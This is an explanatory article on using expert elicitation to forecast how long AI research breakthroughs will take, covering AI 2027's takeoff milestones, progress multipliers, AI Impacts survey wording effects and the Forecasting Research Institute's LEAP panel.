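# Asking Experts How Long AI Research Breakthroughs Will Take, and Combining Their Answers

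## Why forecasters ask experts about research time

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that automates AI programming to AI far better than people at every cognitive task. Forecasting how long a takeoff would last requires estimating how long it would take to do research that nobody has done yet. Some of that research may be ordinary engineering, such as building new training tasks, and some may need breakthroughs, which are advances that a given capability requires but nobody yet knows how to make. No data directly measure how long either would take, so forecasters ask people who know the field and record their answers as probabilities.

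Researchers can plot AI test scores, or the computing power used in training, and extend the trend. But the trend doesn't show when AI will gain a skill that no system has yet shown, so somebody has to judge that. In *Takeoff Forecast*, the AI forecasters Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long people would need to get from an AI that programs superbly to one that does the whole job of a top researcher. They gave a 30% chance that this gap is a scientific problem and not an engineering one. For instance, a research scientist may have to learn from very little data, in a way that the first AI programmers' design does not allow. For that case they guessed two to fifteen years. They cited game-playing AI, which took about a decade to get from AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, to the far more data-efficient EfficientZero. They concluded that obstacles of this sort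 take years but not decades.

That is only one analogy, and it comes from a domain with exact scores. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from.

### Expert elicitation and its usual subjects

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting probability judgements from people with relevant knowledge. The organisers define the quantity in question, choose the experts and give them the available evidence. They then ask the experts which values are plausible and how likely each is, and record their reasons. According to *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies*, by Verdolini, Diaz Anadón and colleagues, analysts pioneered the method in the 1960s and 1970s, mainly for decisions about extreme events. One early case was whether to seed hurricanes with silver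 iodide to weaken them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) lists nuclear uses that include severe reactor accidents, loss-of-coolant accidents and earthquake hazard at nuclear sites. Volcanologists use expert elicitation to forecast eruptions. Energy researchers have asked panels of 3 to 163 specialists what solar power, nuclear power or biofuels will cost decades ahead.

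Data is scarce in all of these subjects. *Expert opinion in risk analysis*, a paper on one large reactor study, explains that some reactor accidents are so rare or so severe that experiments can't settle how they would unfold, so specialists have the best information. Knol and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, describe formal elicitation as one of the few options left when policy has to come before conclusive science. But the NRC describes it as a way to evaluate and combine existing knowledge, not necessarily to create new knowledge, and Granger Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, warned against treating it as a cheap alternative to doing the research.

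The Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat is about as favourable a case as the method has. Since 1997 a scientific panel has met there, usually every six months, to estimate the probabilities of perhaps 10 to 30 events, such as an explosion or a large collapse of the lava dome, typically within the coming year. Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, checked 110 of these probabilities against what happened. Seventy-five concerned threats to life, and 83% of those did better than an uninformed baseline forecast. That baseline is easy to beat, and Aspinall and Wadge helped to run the process they were evaluating. Still, the panel had watched one volcano for 17 years, received fresh data from an observatory, and learned the answers to most of its questions within twelve months.

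The first AI to match the best human researchers will arrive only once. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of forecasts of human-level AI, point out that experts have no track record on this prediction, however well they know the systems, and that historical analogies have limited value for an unprecedented event. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, had earlier distinguished topics on which some people have knowledge that supports a prediction from topics on which no such experts exist. AI researchers know a great deal about how to train models, but much of the argument over takeoff forecasts is about whether that knowledge lets them predict how long an undiscovered method will take to find.

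Energy research is a closer comparison to AI than volcanoes are, because energy experts also have to judge how far research will get. According to Verdolini and colleagues, experts are worth asking even when cost records exist, because they know of recent results that have not yet been published and need not assume that the old trend will continue. For example, the cost of Brazilian sugarcane ethanol began to fall much faster after 1985, so a forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have been too pessimistic. However, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared past forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019 and found that simple models had done better than experts. The models projected costs from the passage of time or from the amount of equipment in use. Their ranges contained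 the true figure much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central estimates were closer to it.

Expert guesses are a poor substitute for a usable data series, and the case for asking AI researchers about breakthroughs rests on the lack of one. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a halfway method, in which Sievert and colleagues asked experts only to rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much customisation they need. The researchers then matched those ratings to the cost declines of earlier technologies. For solar and onshore wind power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. AI forecasters would struggle to copy this method because it needs comparable past cases, and there have been no superhuman researchers.

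### Medians, intervals and the lognormal distribution

A single number leaves out most of what a forecaster needs from an expert. For example, a builder about to renovate a kitchen might think the job is as likely to take more than six weeks as less, which makes six weeks the builder's median. The builder might also see a 10% chance of finishing in under three weeks and a 10% chance of taking more than twelve. Three to twelve weeks is then the builder's 80% interval, meaning the builder sees an 80% chance that the job will take between three and twelve weeks.

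The builder's answers are symmetrical as ratios, since twelve weeks is double the median of six and three weeks is half of it. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve, often suits durations that could be several times longer or shorter than the median. An ordinary bell curve does not fit these answers because it is symmetrical around its centre, so one centred at six weeks with a 10% chance of more than twelve must also have a 10% chance of less than zero.

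If a duration T has a median of six weeks, the bell curve for ln T is centred at ln 6. On any bell curve, the point with 10% of the probability above it lies about 1.28 standard deviations above the centre. The interval puts that point at ln 12, which is ln 12 − ln 6 = ln 2 above the centre, so the standard deviation σ of ln T is ln 2 / 1.28, or about 0.54.

The curve that results leans to one side, and this has consequences for anyone who reads a forecast:

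- The most likely duration, at the peak of the curve, is 6 × e^(−σ²), about four and a half weeks.
- The median is still six weeks.
- The average is 6 × e^(σ²/2), about seven weeks, because a few very long jobs pull it up.
- The chance that the job takes more than 24 weeks, four times the median, is about one in 200.

Kokotajlo and Lifland make a similar estimate for research. If the skills that an AI programmer lacks need only new training tasks, and no more computing power, they estimate that the human work would take a median of two years, with an 80% interval of one to four. As in the kitchen estimate, the interval runs from half the median to double it.

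### AI 2027 and its milestones

The best-known forecast to rest on such estimates is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a month-by-month scenario based on trends, war games and expert feedback. Its supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*, covers the last stretch of the scenario and divides it by four milestones. A superhuman coder (SC) does the programming of AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, faster and in many copies. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) exceeds the best human AI researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher at a leading company. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

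For each gap between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would take to do the research without AI help and with fixed computing power. They then adjusted this human-only time for how much AI would speed up the work, and got a median of about one year from SC to ASI, with wide uncertainty.

Many readers took the title for a central estimate. In November 2025 the scenario's writers added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can be earlier than the median, as with the kitchen, because a project can run late by more than it can finish early.

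Some of the scenario can already be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on its measurable quantities was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July 2026 raised that to about 75%. The human-only times are harder to grade because once AI does much of the research, nobody will observe how long people would have taken without it.

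### Three sources of doubt

If a panel of AI researchers reports a median of five years for some step, the figure could mislead because each expert is unsure, because the experts disagree, or because they have all made the same mistake. A forecaster has to distinguish these problems because each needs a different remedy.

The 80% interval expresses an expert's own uncertainty. The builder knows that deliveries run late and widens the range to allow for it. Verdolini and colleagues report that experts, like everyone else, usually give ranges that are too narrow. They find that this overconfidence grows with the difficulty of the task and shrinks when people repeat a task and see the results. Estimating the time to an unknown breakthrough is hard, and the results come late or never. An interval of two to fifteen years should therefore probably be treated as the minimum uncertainty.

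A forecaster who asks only one expert can't tell how much experts disagree, even if that expert gives a range. One researcher may say one to four years and another eight to thirty. Differences this large do occur. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. Loose definitions explain part of the disagreement about human-level AI, but Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, reach very different conclusions.

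Shared error is the part of the experts' mistakes that they have in common. If five builders all wrongly assume that the old wiring is sound, all five estimates will be too short, and so will their average. Something similar may have happened with solar power. Most of the energy panels gave their estimates before 2010, when prices began to fall rapidly. Verdolini and colleagues could not tell whether the experts had missed a lasting change or a temporary deviation. Meng and colleagues' later check against 2019 costs suggests that the change was lasting. Both experts and trend models had underestimated progress in almost every technology, probably because policy and markets had reshaped the whole sector. Using trend models instead of experts would have reduced this error but not eliminated it.

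Write each expert's error as s + u, where s is the part that the whole panel shares and u is the part specific to that expert. As the panel grows, the u's tend to cancel, because some are too high and others too low, but s stays the same. This is why Verdolini and colleagues advise organisers to look for experts with different backgrounds before looking for more of them. In some studies, the gain from each extra expert dwindled after only three or four. AI researchers read the same papers, and many of them work with similar methods at a handful of companies. If they all overrate what those methods can do, or all underrate it, their answers will be close together, and that agreement will look like evidence that they are right.

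## What exactly the expert is asked to estimate

Organisers can only compare or average experts' answers if the experts all answered the same question. "How long until the breakthrough?" is too incomplete for that, because each expert has to fill in the missing details, and different experts will fill them in differently. The organisers need to settle four things in advance:

- What counts as success. It could be a working prototype or a product that millions of people use.
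- Which clock runs. Three calendar years and three years of work by today's team are different amounts of research if the team is growing.
- What stays constant. The answer depends on whether the researchers get more staff, more computing power or help from AI.
- What to answer if the advance turns out to be unnecessary or impossible. An expert who sees a one-in-five chance that nobody will ever need it can't express that as a number of years.

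### An informal question about neuralese

Neuralese, one of the breakthroughs in *AI 2027*, shows what happens when these details are missing. Today's language models do their longer reasoning by writing text, which is then fed back to them as input. Each token (unit of text) carries little information, about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens according to Kokotajlo and colleagues (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6), whereas the vectors that pass between a model's layers contain thousands of numbers. A model reasoning in neuralese would feed those vectors straight back into its early layers, with no text in between. Neuralese could carry over 1,000 times more information than text, but people would struggle to read it. In the scenario, it arrives in March 2027 and helps produce the first SC.

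Kokotajlo explained where that date came from in a comment on Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a blog post that criticised the scenario. In 2023 and 2024 he would ask friends at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind how far this sort of architecture was from being used in flagship models. They generally answered "a few years away". He added that this was not a large or scientific survey, and that he wasn't confident about 2027 in particular.

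Kokotajlo asked about flagship models, so the early prototypes don't count. Researchers at Meta published one in 2024, and *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied models that run the same layers several times before producing each token. But the phrase "this sort of architecture" is vague. Turing Post's *Latent reasoning* distinguishes designs that keep a partly visible stream of tokens from designs that abandon tokens altogether, and lists half a dozen competing names for them.

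The vagueness began to matter in 2026, when the news site The Information reported on the design of Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model. *What is neuralese?* (2026), an explainer written the next day, called Astra a possible hybrid, because it appeared to loop some internal layers but still needed readable text to reason well. It also said that no publicly available model was known to use neuralese. The friends were about right if Astra counts, but otherwise the event they were forecasting may still be years away.

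A prediction market question with a deadline at the end of 2030, *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"...?*, has a stricter test. The model must be state of the art and have millions of users. The question's creator added the guiding principle that the answer is yes if people can't follow the model's thinking. That makes readability the test instead of architecture, so a model that thinks in a mixture of text, images and video would probably count. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a Google DeepMind measure of roughly how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without putting it into words. An organiser could instead pick a depth and ask when a flagship model will exceed it.

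It is also unclear whether the friends' estimate allowed for AI speeding up the work, though they most likely meant calendar time. Suppose they meant early 2029 at the 2024 pace of research. In the scenario, AI has tripled the pace of algorithmic progress by January 2027, so the remaining two years of work would take about eight months. But if the friends had already allowed for AI's help, shortening their estimate would count that help twice.

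It is also unclear what had to happen during those few years. Kokotajlo and colleagues guessed that companies had held back from using neuralese because the gains were too small to justify less efficient training. A model learning from ordinary text can practise predicting every word of a known sentence at once, but with neuralese it has to work through the words in order. If they are right, the date depends on when the trade-off becomes worthwhile as well as on a discovery.

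Finally, the advance might not be needed. Replying under Lunt's post, Kokotajlo agreed that the lack of neuralese was probably holding AI back, but he wasn't convinced that an SC required it. He argued that the first viable aeroplanes were very poor compared with today's, and that the first SC could be inefficient too. Companies might also never switch to neuralese. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists several reasons, including less efficient training and the business value of being able to read a model's reasoning. A friend who was sure that neuralese was coming and a friend who thought it would take three years, if it came at all, could both have said "a few years away".

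### How AI 2027 defines success

Kokotajlo and Lifland defined their four milestones much more exactly. In their short definitions, an SC or SAR is "faster" and a company can run "lots of copies", and their full definitions give numbers for both.

| Milestone | Work it covers | Standard it has to meet |
|---|---|---|
| SC | The coding in AI research, such as implementing experiments but not choosing them | With 5% of its computing budget, the company can run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers. On average, each finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's top coder. |
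| SAR | The whole job of the best human AI researcher | The same numbers, with the best researcher in place of the top coder |
| SIAR | The same job as the SAR | The same speed and number of copies. The gap in skill between SAR and SIAR is twice the gap between an automated median researcher at the company and an SAR. |
| ASI | Every cognitive task | Its lead over the best human professional is twice the best professional's lead over the median one, across the whole field. |

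The 30-fold speed is how quickly the AI finishes tasks, not how quickly it "thinks", and it excludes time spent waiting for experiments. The agents' expertise must also be varied enough for them to stand in for top people with different specialities. Lunt regards the forecast as guesswork but thought these definitions were basically fine, though he objected that they treat coders as differing only in speed.

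Even exact definitions are easy to misread. For a company with 100 coders, the SC has to be as useful as 3,000 copies of those coders working at 30 times their normal speed. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast, the host Daniel Filan at first thought that 30 times as many AI agents, working 30 times as fast, only had to match the company's existing coders. An expert who made the same mistake would be forecasting a much weaker system, and would probably give an earlier date.

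Definitions also change between forecasts. *AI Futures Model* (2025), an update by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed the main coding milestone to the "automated coder", which only has to replace a company's human coders at their normal speed and number. The update kept the name SAR but dropped the 30-fold requirements. A forecaster who averaged an April 2025 estimate for "SAR" with a December 2025 one would therefore be combining dates for two different events.

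### Human-only time and the progress multiplier

Human-only time assumes that the researchers have no AI help or extra computing power. For the step from SC to SAR, for example, Kokotajlo and Lifland also keep the number of researchers fixed and don't let them train any system with more computing power than the SC's training took. The time is also "software-only", meaning that the researchers can improve only algorithms and data. The estimate has to allow for diminishing returns, since good ideas get harder to find as the researchers use up the easy ones.

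AI researchers need models to experiment on, so "without AI" can't mean no AI at all. Kokotajlo and Lifland let the researchers study models and use them in a "static role", such as generating training data, but don't let them use AI to choose or run experiments or to improve the training process.

The progress multiplier adds back the effect of AI help. It is the number of weeks of research without AI that would produce as much progress as one week with it. If a company improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without any AI from after 2024, its multiplier is 5. The weeks include time spent waiting for experiments, so an AI that codes 30 times faster raises the multiplier by much less than a factor of 30. Gains from extra computing power don't count.

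The human staff in this comparison are hypothetical too. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume the workforce a leading company would have had if past hiring trends had continued. Otherwise a company could raise its multiplier without improving its AI, by firing the researchers whom AI had made redundant.

If the multiplier stays constant, the calendar time is the human-only time divided by the multiplier. For example, three years of human research at a multiplier of 5 would take 0.6 years, or about seven months. But the multiplier rises as AI improves, so Kokotajlo and Lifland simulate each step with a multiplier that rises from its value at one milestone to its value at the next.

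Lifland said on AXRP that the speed of AI progress depends both on how good the researchers are and on how many easy discoveries remain. An AI that multiplied research speed by a million would transform research today, but it would achieve very little near the limits of what algorithms can do. Experts are therefore asked to estimate a multiplier, which compares people and AI at the same stage of the research, instead of the speed of progress.

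Kokotajlo and colleagues give an example in which, with ordinary human research, the computing needed to train a model like GPT-4 halves every year. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days. The AI would also run out of improvements sooner, after 18 to 37 days if people would have run out after five to ten years.

Lifland and his co-authors ignored diminishing returns in their separate forecast of when an SC would arrive. They assumed that a twofold speed-up would double the rate of progress for as long as it lasted. The AI Futures Project corrected this error in December 2025 and also lowered its estimate of how much AI helps before the SC arrives. Together, the two changes made the projected date about two years later.

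The multiplier has more evidence behind it than human-only time does. AI researchers have some experience relevant to the multiplier, so they can estimate how much slower they would work with a tenth of their computing power, or how much faster their company would go if everyone matched its best researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland used small surveys on both of these questions but had none for human-only time. Kokotajlo supplied some of those figures, and Lifland extrapolated from Kokotajlo's ideas to the other steps. Lifland now thinks the method's biggest weakness is that it's hard to know how to ask about human-only time at all.

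The question is hard because an expert has to imagine a company that owns an SC but refuses to use it for research for years. Filan asked whether the humans in the SC definition were allowed to use AI. Lifland said they were not, and that giving it up would not disrupt their work. Filan works at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, and he said METR could no longer properly measure how much AI speeds people up because nobody wanted to work without it. Leaving the SC's help out of the estimate is still worthwhile because it prevents a real error, but experts have little experience to draw on when they answer.

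### Cases that strain the definitions

Some milestones might arrive together. An SC needs only to be superhuman at coding, but it will also have some research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. If coding is the last research skill that AI masters, the first SC will already be an SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave this a 15% chance, partly because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines. The human-only time would then be zero, which a lognormal distribution can't include, so they had to state this possibility separately.

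The SIAR causes a different problem, because its definition extrapolates from a gap between people to one that nobody has observed. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure skill on a logarithmic scale, so doubling the gap means squaring the ratio. If the best researcher's work is worth three times the median researcher's, the SIAR's is worth nine times the best researcher's. (Their definition also mentions "2 doublings more", which would literally give twelve, but their calculations square the ratio.) The result depends heavily on the starting ratio. If an expert thinks that ratio is two, the SIAR's work is worth four times as much as the best researcher's, but if the expert thinks it is six, the SIAR's work is worth 36 times as much.

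The AI Futures Project later tried to make this more exact. Its new definition measures an AI's skill by how rare it would be among endless researchers drawn from the process that produced the company's staff, as if from parallel Earths. A bell curve converts that rarity into a number of standard deviations above the median. An SIAR must be three times as far above the median as the best researcher is. If the best researcher is one in a thousand, or about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, the SIAR is at about 9.3, a level only about one researcher in 10²⁰ would reach. No expert has met anyone remotely like that, so it's doubtful that the added precision makes the time any easier to estimate.

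The multiplier stops working once AI makes discoveries that people never would. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare these to human discoveries that chimpanzees could never have made. No number of weeks of human research equals one week of such work, so N is infinite. They aren't sure how to handle this, but suggest reading a multiplier of 1,000,000 as a rough average over fields where AI is 1,000 times faster and fields where people would never succeed.

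Human-only time may also be infinite, because unaided people with a fixed supply of chips might never build an ASI. The top of Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for that last step is a million years, which in practice means never. If both the human-only time and the multiplier are infinite, dividing one by the other gives no calendar time. For that step, it may be better to ask experts directly for a calendar time, with AI help allowed and the growth in computing power stated. That question would at least have an answer, though experts' estimates would again mix the skill of the researchers with the difficulty of the remaining problems.

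## How the wording and the procedure change the answer

Once organisers know what they want to forecast, they still have to choose how to ask about it. They can ask for the year by which a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving, or for the chance that it arrives within 20 years. They can also ask about one broad capability or about the jobs and tasks within it. AI researchers give dates that differ by decades depending on how they are asked, although an expert with consistent beliefs would give the same forecast either way.

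### The AI Impacts surveys

The best evidence on wording comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016 and randomly varies the questions each researcher gets. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had recently published at one of six leading AI venues.

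According to Grace's *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*, the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone whose contact details it could find. It offered payment and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI risk would have no special reason to take part. It also had test respondents think aloud as they answered, to find questions that people misunderstood. About 15% of the researchers responded, a rate Grace considers typical or high for a survey this large.

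Most respondents probably decided on their answers during the survey. It took about 15 minutes, and only 7.6% of them said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Each respondent got a random selection of the questions, so if two large groups give very different answers, the cause is almost certainly the questions rather than who was in each group.

Grace ran another survey in 2024 and in October 2025 said its results were "coming soon". They don't appear to have come out since, so the 2023 figures are still the latest.

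### Every task or every occupation

One group of 1,714 respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone would use them for it.

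| Survey | Respondents in the whole survey | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These dates come from averaging the respondents' probability curves, so they depend partly on how analysts fit and combine the curves (discussed in Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). But none of these choices obviously explains a gap this large.

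An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much, but they point out that only the first group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That could explain a 69-year gap only if respondents thought a severe disruption quite likely.

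They also point out that the second group had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. These respondents then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and say when that would happen. This may well be the main reason their date was later. Both dates depend on whatever is hardest to automate, but only the second group had to think about what that would be. If that is the reason, the later date is the more careful answer, though not necessarily the more accurate one, since people can be wrong about what will be hard to automate.

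One of those four occupations, AI researcher, matters directly to takeoff forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) breaks down the answers to the 2016 survey by where respondents took their first degree. Those who studied in Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, but did not expect them to be able to replace AI researchers for 109 years. For North America the figures were 74 and about 124 years. AI research is one of the tasks people do, so both groups' answers are contradictory. Only a subset of the 352 respondents answered the occupation questions, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, a forecaster who wanted a date for AI that can do a top researcher's job could have used either the figure for every task or the figure for AI researchers.

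The 2023 AI Impacts survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks, including folding laundry, fine-tuning a language model and building a payment processing site from scratch. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year, if the lab chose to. Each respondent judged four tasks, so each task got about 250 estimates. The respondents gave all but six tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

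Answers about these tasks were much steadier than answers about AI as a whole. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved earlier by an average of one year, while the date for machines doing every task moved earlier by 13 years and the date for machines doing every occupation by 48. Near dates have less room to move, which explains some of the difference. But between 2016 and 2023, the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in both surveys moved later, while the date for machines doing every task moved 14 years earlier. The respondents evidently did not work out the overall date by adding up what they believed about particular tasks.

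Most items on a list of tasks come due soon enough for someone to check the forecasts, but somebody has to decide which tasks matter. A researcher could estimate all 39 dates well and still have little idea when AI will develop research taste.

### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of two formats for all the questions about dates. In the "fixed-probabilities" format, respondents estimated the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the "fixed-years" format, they estimated the chance that it would happen within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50.

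In both formats, respondents give three points on the same curve. Yet in 2023 the 50% point for machines doing every task was 17 years away for the group given fixed probabilities and 34 years away for the group given fixed years. The headline date of 2047, which was 24 years away, comes from combining the two groups' answers.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found the same effect in a separate 2019 survey, where the fixed-probabilities format made timelines 57% shorter. In 2016 the effect appeared in every question about dates. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote that earlier forecasting research gave no clear guidance on which format is more accurate, so they averaged the two. That is reasonable when nobody knows which answer is better, but there is no particular reason to think the average of 17 and 34 years is right either.

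Takeoff forecasts usually rely on fixed-probabilities questions. Experts give a median and an 80% interval, which are the numbers of years within which they think the work has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being finished. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a median of two years, with an interval of one to four, for skills that need only new training tasks. If fixed-years questions doubled their median, as they did in the AI Impacts survey, it would become four years, which they had given only a 10% chance of exceeding. Nobody has shown that the effect is as large for short research projects as for distant milestones, but organisers can easily test for it by also asking for the chance that the work takes more than four years. An expert who gave the same interval but answers 30% has contradicted it and can decide which answer to change.

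Wording distorts comparisons over time less, as long as it stays the same. The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 was smaller than the 17-year difference between the formats, but both surveys used both formats, so that difference is no reason to dismiss the shift as noise. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years that the formats gave together in 2022. The surveys are therefore better evidence of a shift in researchers' expectations toward earlier dates than of any particular date.

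Looser definitions don't always produce earlier dates. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents about machines that could do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is a much lower bar than the 2016 survey's definition, which required doing every task better and more cheaply, but the 50% date was 2060, compared with 2058 in 2016. The surveys were three years apart and had different respondents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. Still, it suggests that many respondents gave a date for a general idea of human-level AI and paid little attention to the exact definition. If so, the detailed definitions in *AI 2027* would help only experts who had time to absorb them.

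### Direct questions and decomposed ones

Organisers can also ask for quantities that the expert knows better than the date, and calculate the date from those. AI Impacts did this by asking respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If an area has covered a fraction f of the distance in y years, and the pace stays constant, it will need y(1 − f)/f more years. For example, an area that has covered 40% of the distance in ten years will need another 15.

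The median result was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years that the direct question gave for every task and far from the 93 years for every occupation. This seems to favour the earlier date, but the match could be luck, because the calculation has two errors that may partly cancel. It ignores acceleration, which would shorten the time, although 60% of respondents said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there and only 17% said it had been slower. It also dates human-level performance in one area at a time, which makes the estimate too short, because machines can't do every task until they reach that level in the slowest area.

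*AI 2027* also uses a decomposition, dividing human-only time by a progress multiplier. Splitting a question up makes the reasoning visible and lets readers object to one input without rejecting the rest. It improves accuracy only if the experts know more about the parts than about the whole. Researchers who have worked on a problem for ten years know something about how far it has come, but they have no comparable experience with human-only time.

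### Conditional dates

A forecast date depends on the conditions stated in the question. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a 2011 poll of 35 conference participants that asked for dates "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". The median answer for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050. An unconditional forecast would have to include the chance of such a catastrophe, which would make the date later.

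Some questions about when an event will happen assume that it happens at all, a condition that is easier to miss. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its expert panel how likely it was that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100, and when it would arrive if it did. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median probability of 80% and a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. All three dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

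Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives an unconditional forecast. The chance of AGI is then 0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 75% = 60% by 2065, so it reaches 50% in roughly 2057. This calculation is approximate because the median probability and the median date may come from different experts. A headline of "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be about seven years too early.

The two-part format is still better than asking only for years, as AI Impacts' fixed-probabilities format does, because experts who think AGI may never arrive can say so.

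Asking conditional questions can also make a forecast more useful. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how dates would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices, because a government can't do much with a probability alone. For a takeoff forecast, organisers could ask for the time from SC to SAR if computing power stays fixed, and again if it doubles each year. The difference would show how much the estimate depends on growth in computing power.

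### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI's panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in 2025 with 339 experts, including computer scientists, people from the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. The project's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys that also cover the general public. LEAP also includes superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments.

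AI Impacts recruits a new sample for each survey, whereas LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly and can measure whether they change their minds. In both mid-2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters answered a question about AI's impact by 2040. On a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology comparable to electricity, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Zhang and colleagues had earlier resurveyed 49 people from the 2016 AI Impacts survey. Their 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small to rule out chance.

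LEAP also measures how much of the overall uncertainty comes from disagreement. If a forecaster gives every expert equal weight and merges their distributions into one, then

variance of the merged distribution = average variance within each expert's distribution + variance between the experts' means.

The white paper found that disagreement between experts, the second term, makes up about half of the total variance. Suppose each expert's own distribution has a standard deviation of three years, and the disagreement between experts is equally large. The merged distribution then has a standard deviation of √(9 + 9), or about 4.2 years. A forecaster who interviewed only one of these experts would see about 70% of that spread.

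The LEAP experts gave 2050 as their date for AGI, while the AI Impacts respondents, surveyed two and a half years earlier, gave 2047 for AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. This looks odd because AGI as LEAP defines it should be easier to achieve. The system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in each occupation, but only non-physical work counts, and it can cost up to five times as much as human labour. LEAP's superforecasters gave 2047 for the same definition.

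This isn't good evidence that experts have become more sceptical. LEAP includes economists and policy researchers, whom AI Impacts did not seek out. The AGI in its question must be commercially available, not merely feasible, and more than half of the panel must agree that it exists. FRI's post is also confusing, because a footnote describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance", which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

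#### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. FRI asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. *Introducing LEAP*, the launch post, originally presented these figures as the chances of each scenario.

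A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), made two objections. The first was that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load some dishwashers. The critic argued that respondents might treat this as a minimum and shift all their answers upwards. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers progress slower than the slow scenario, and that LEAP has other questions for a wider range of outcomes. They added that some people had complained instead that the slow scenario had already happened.

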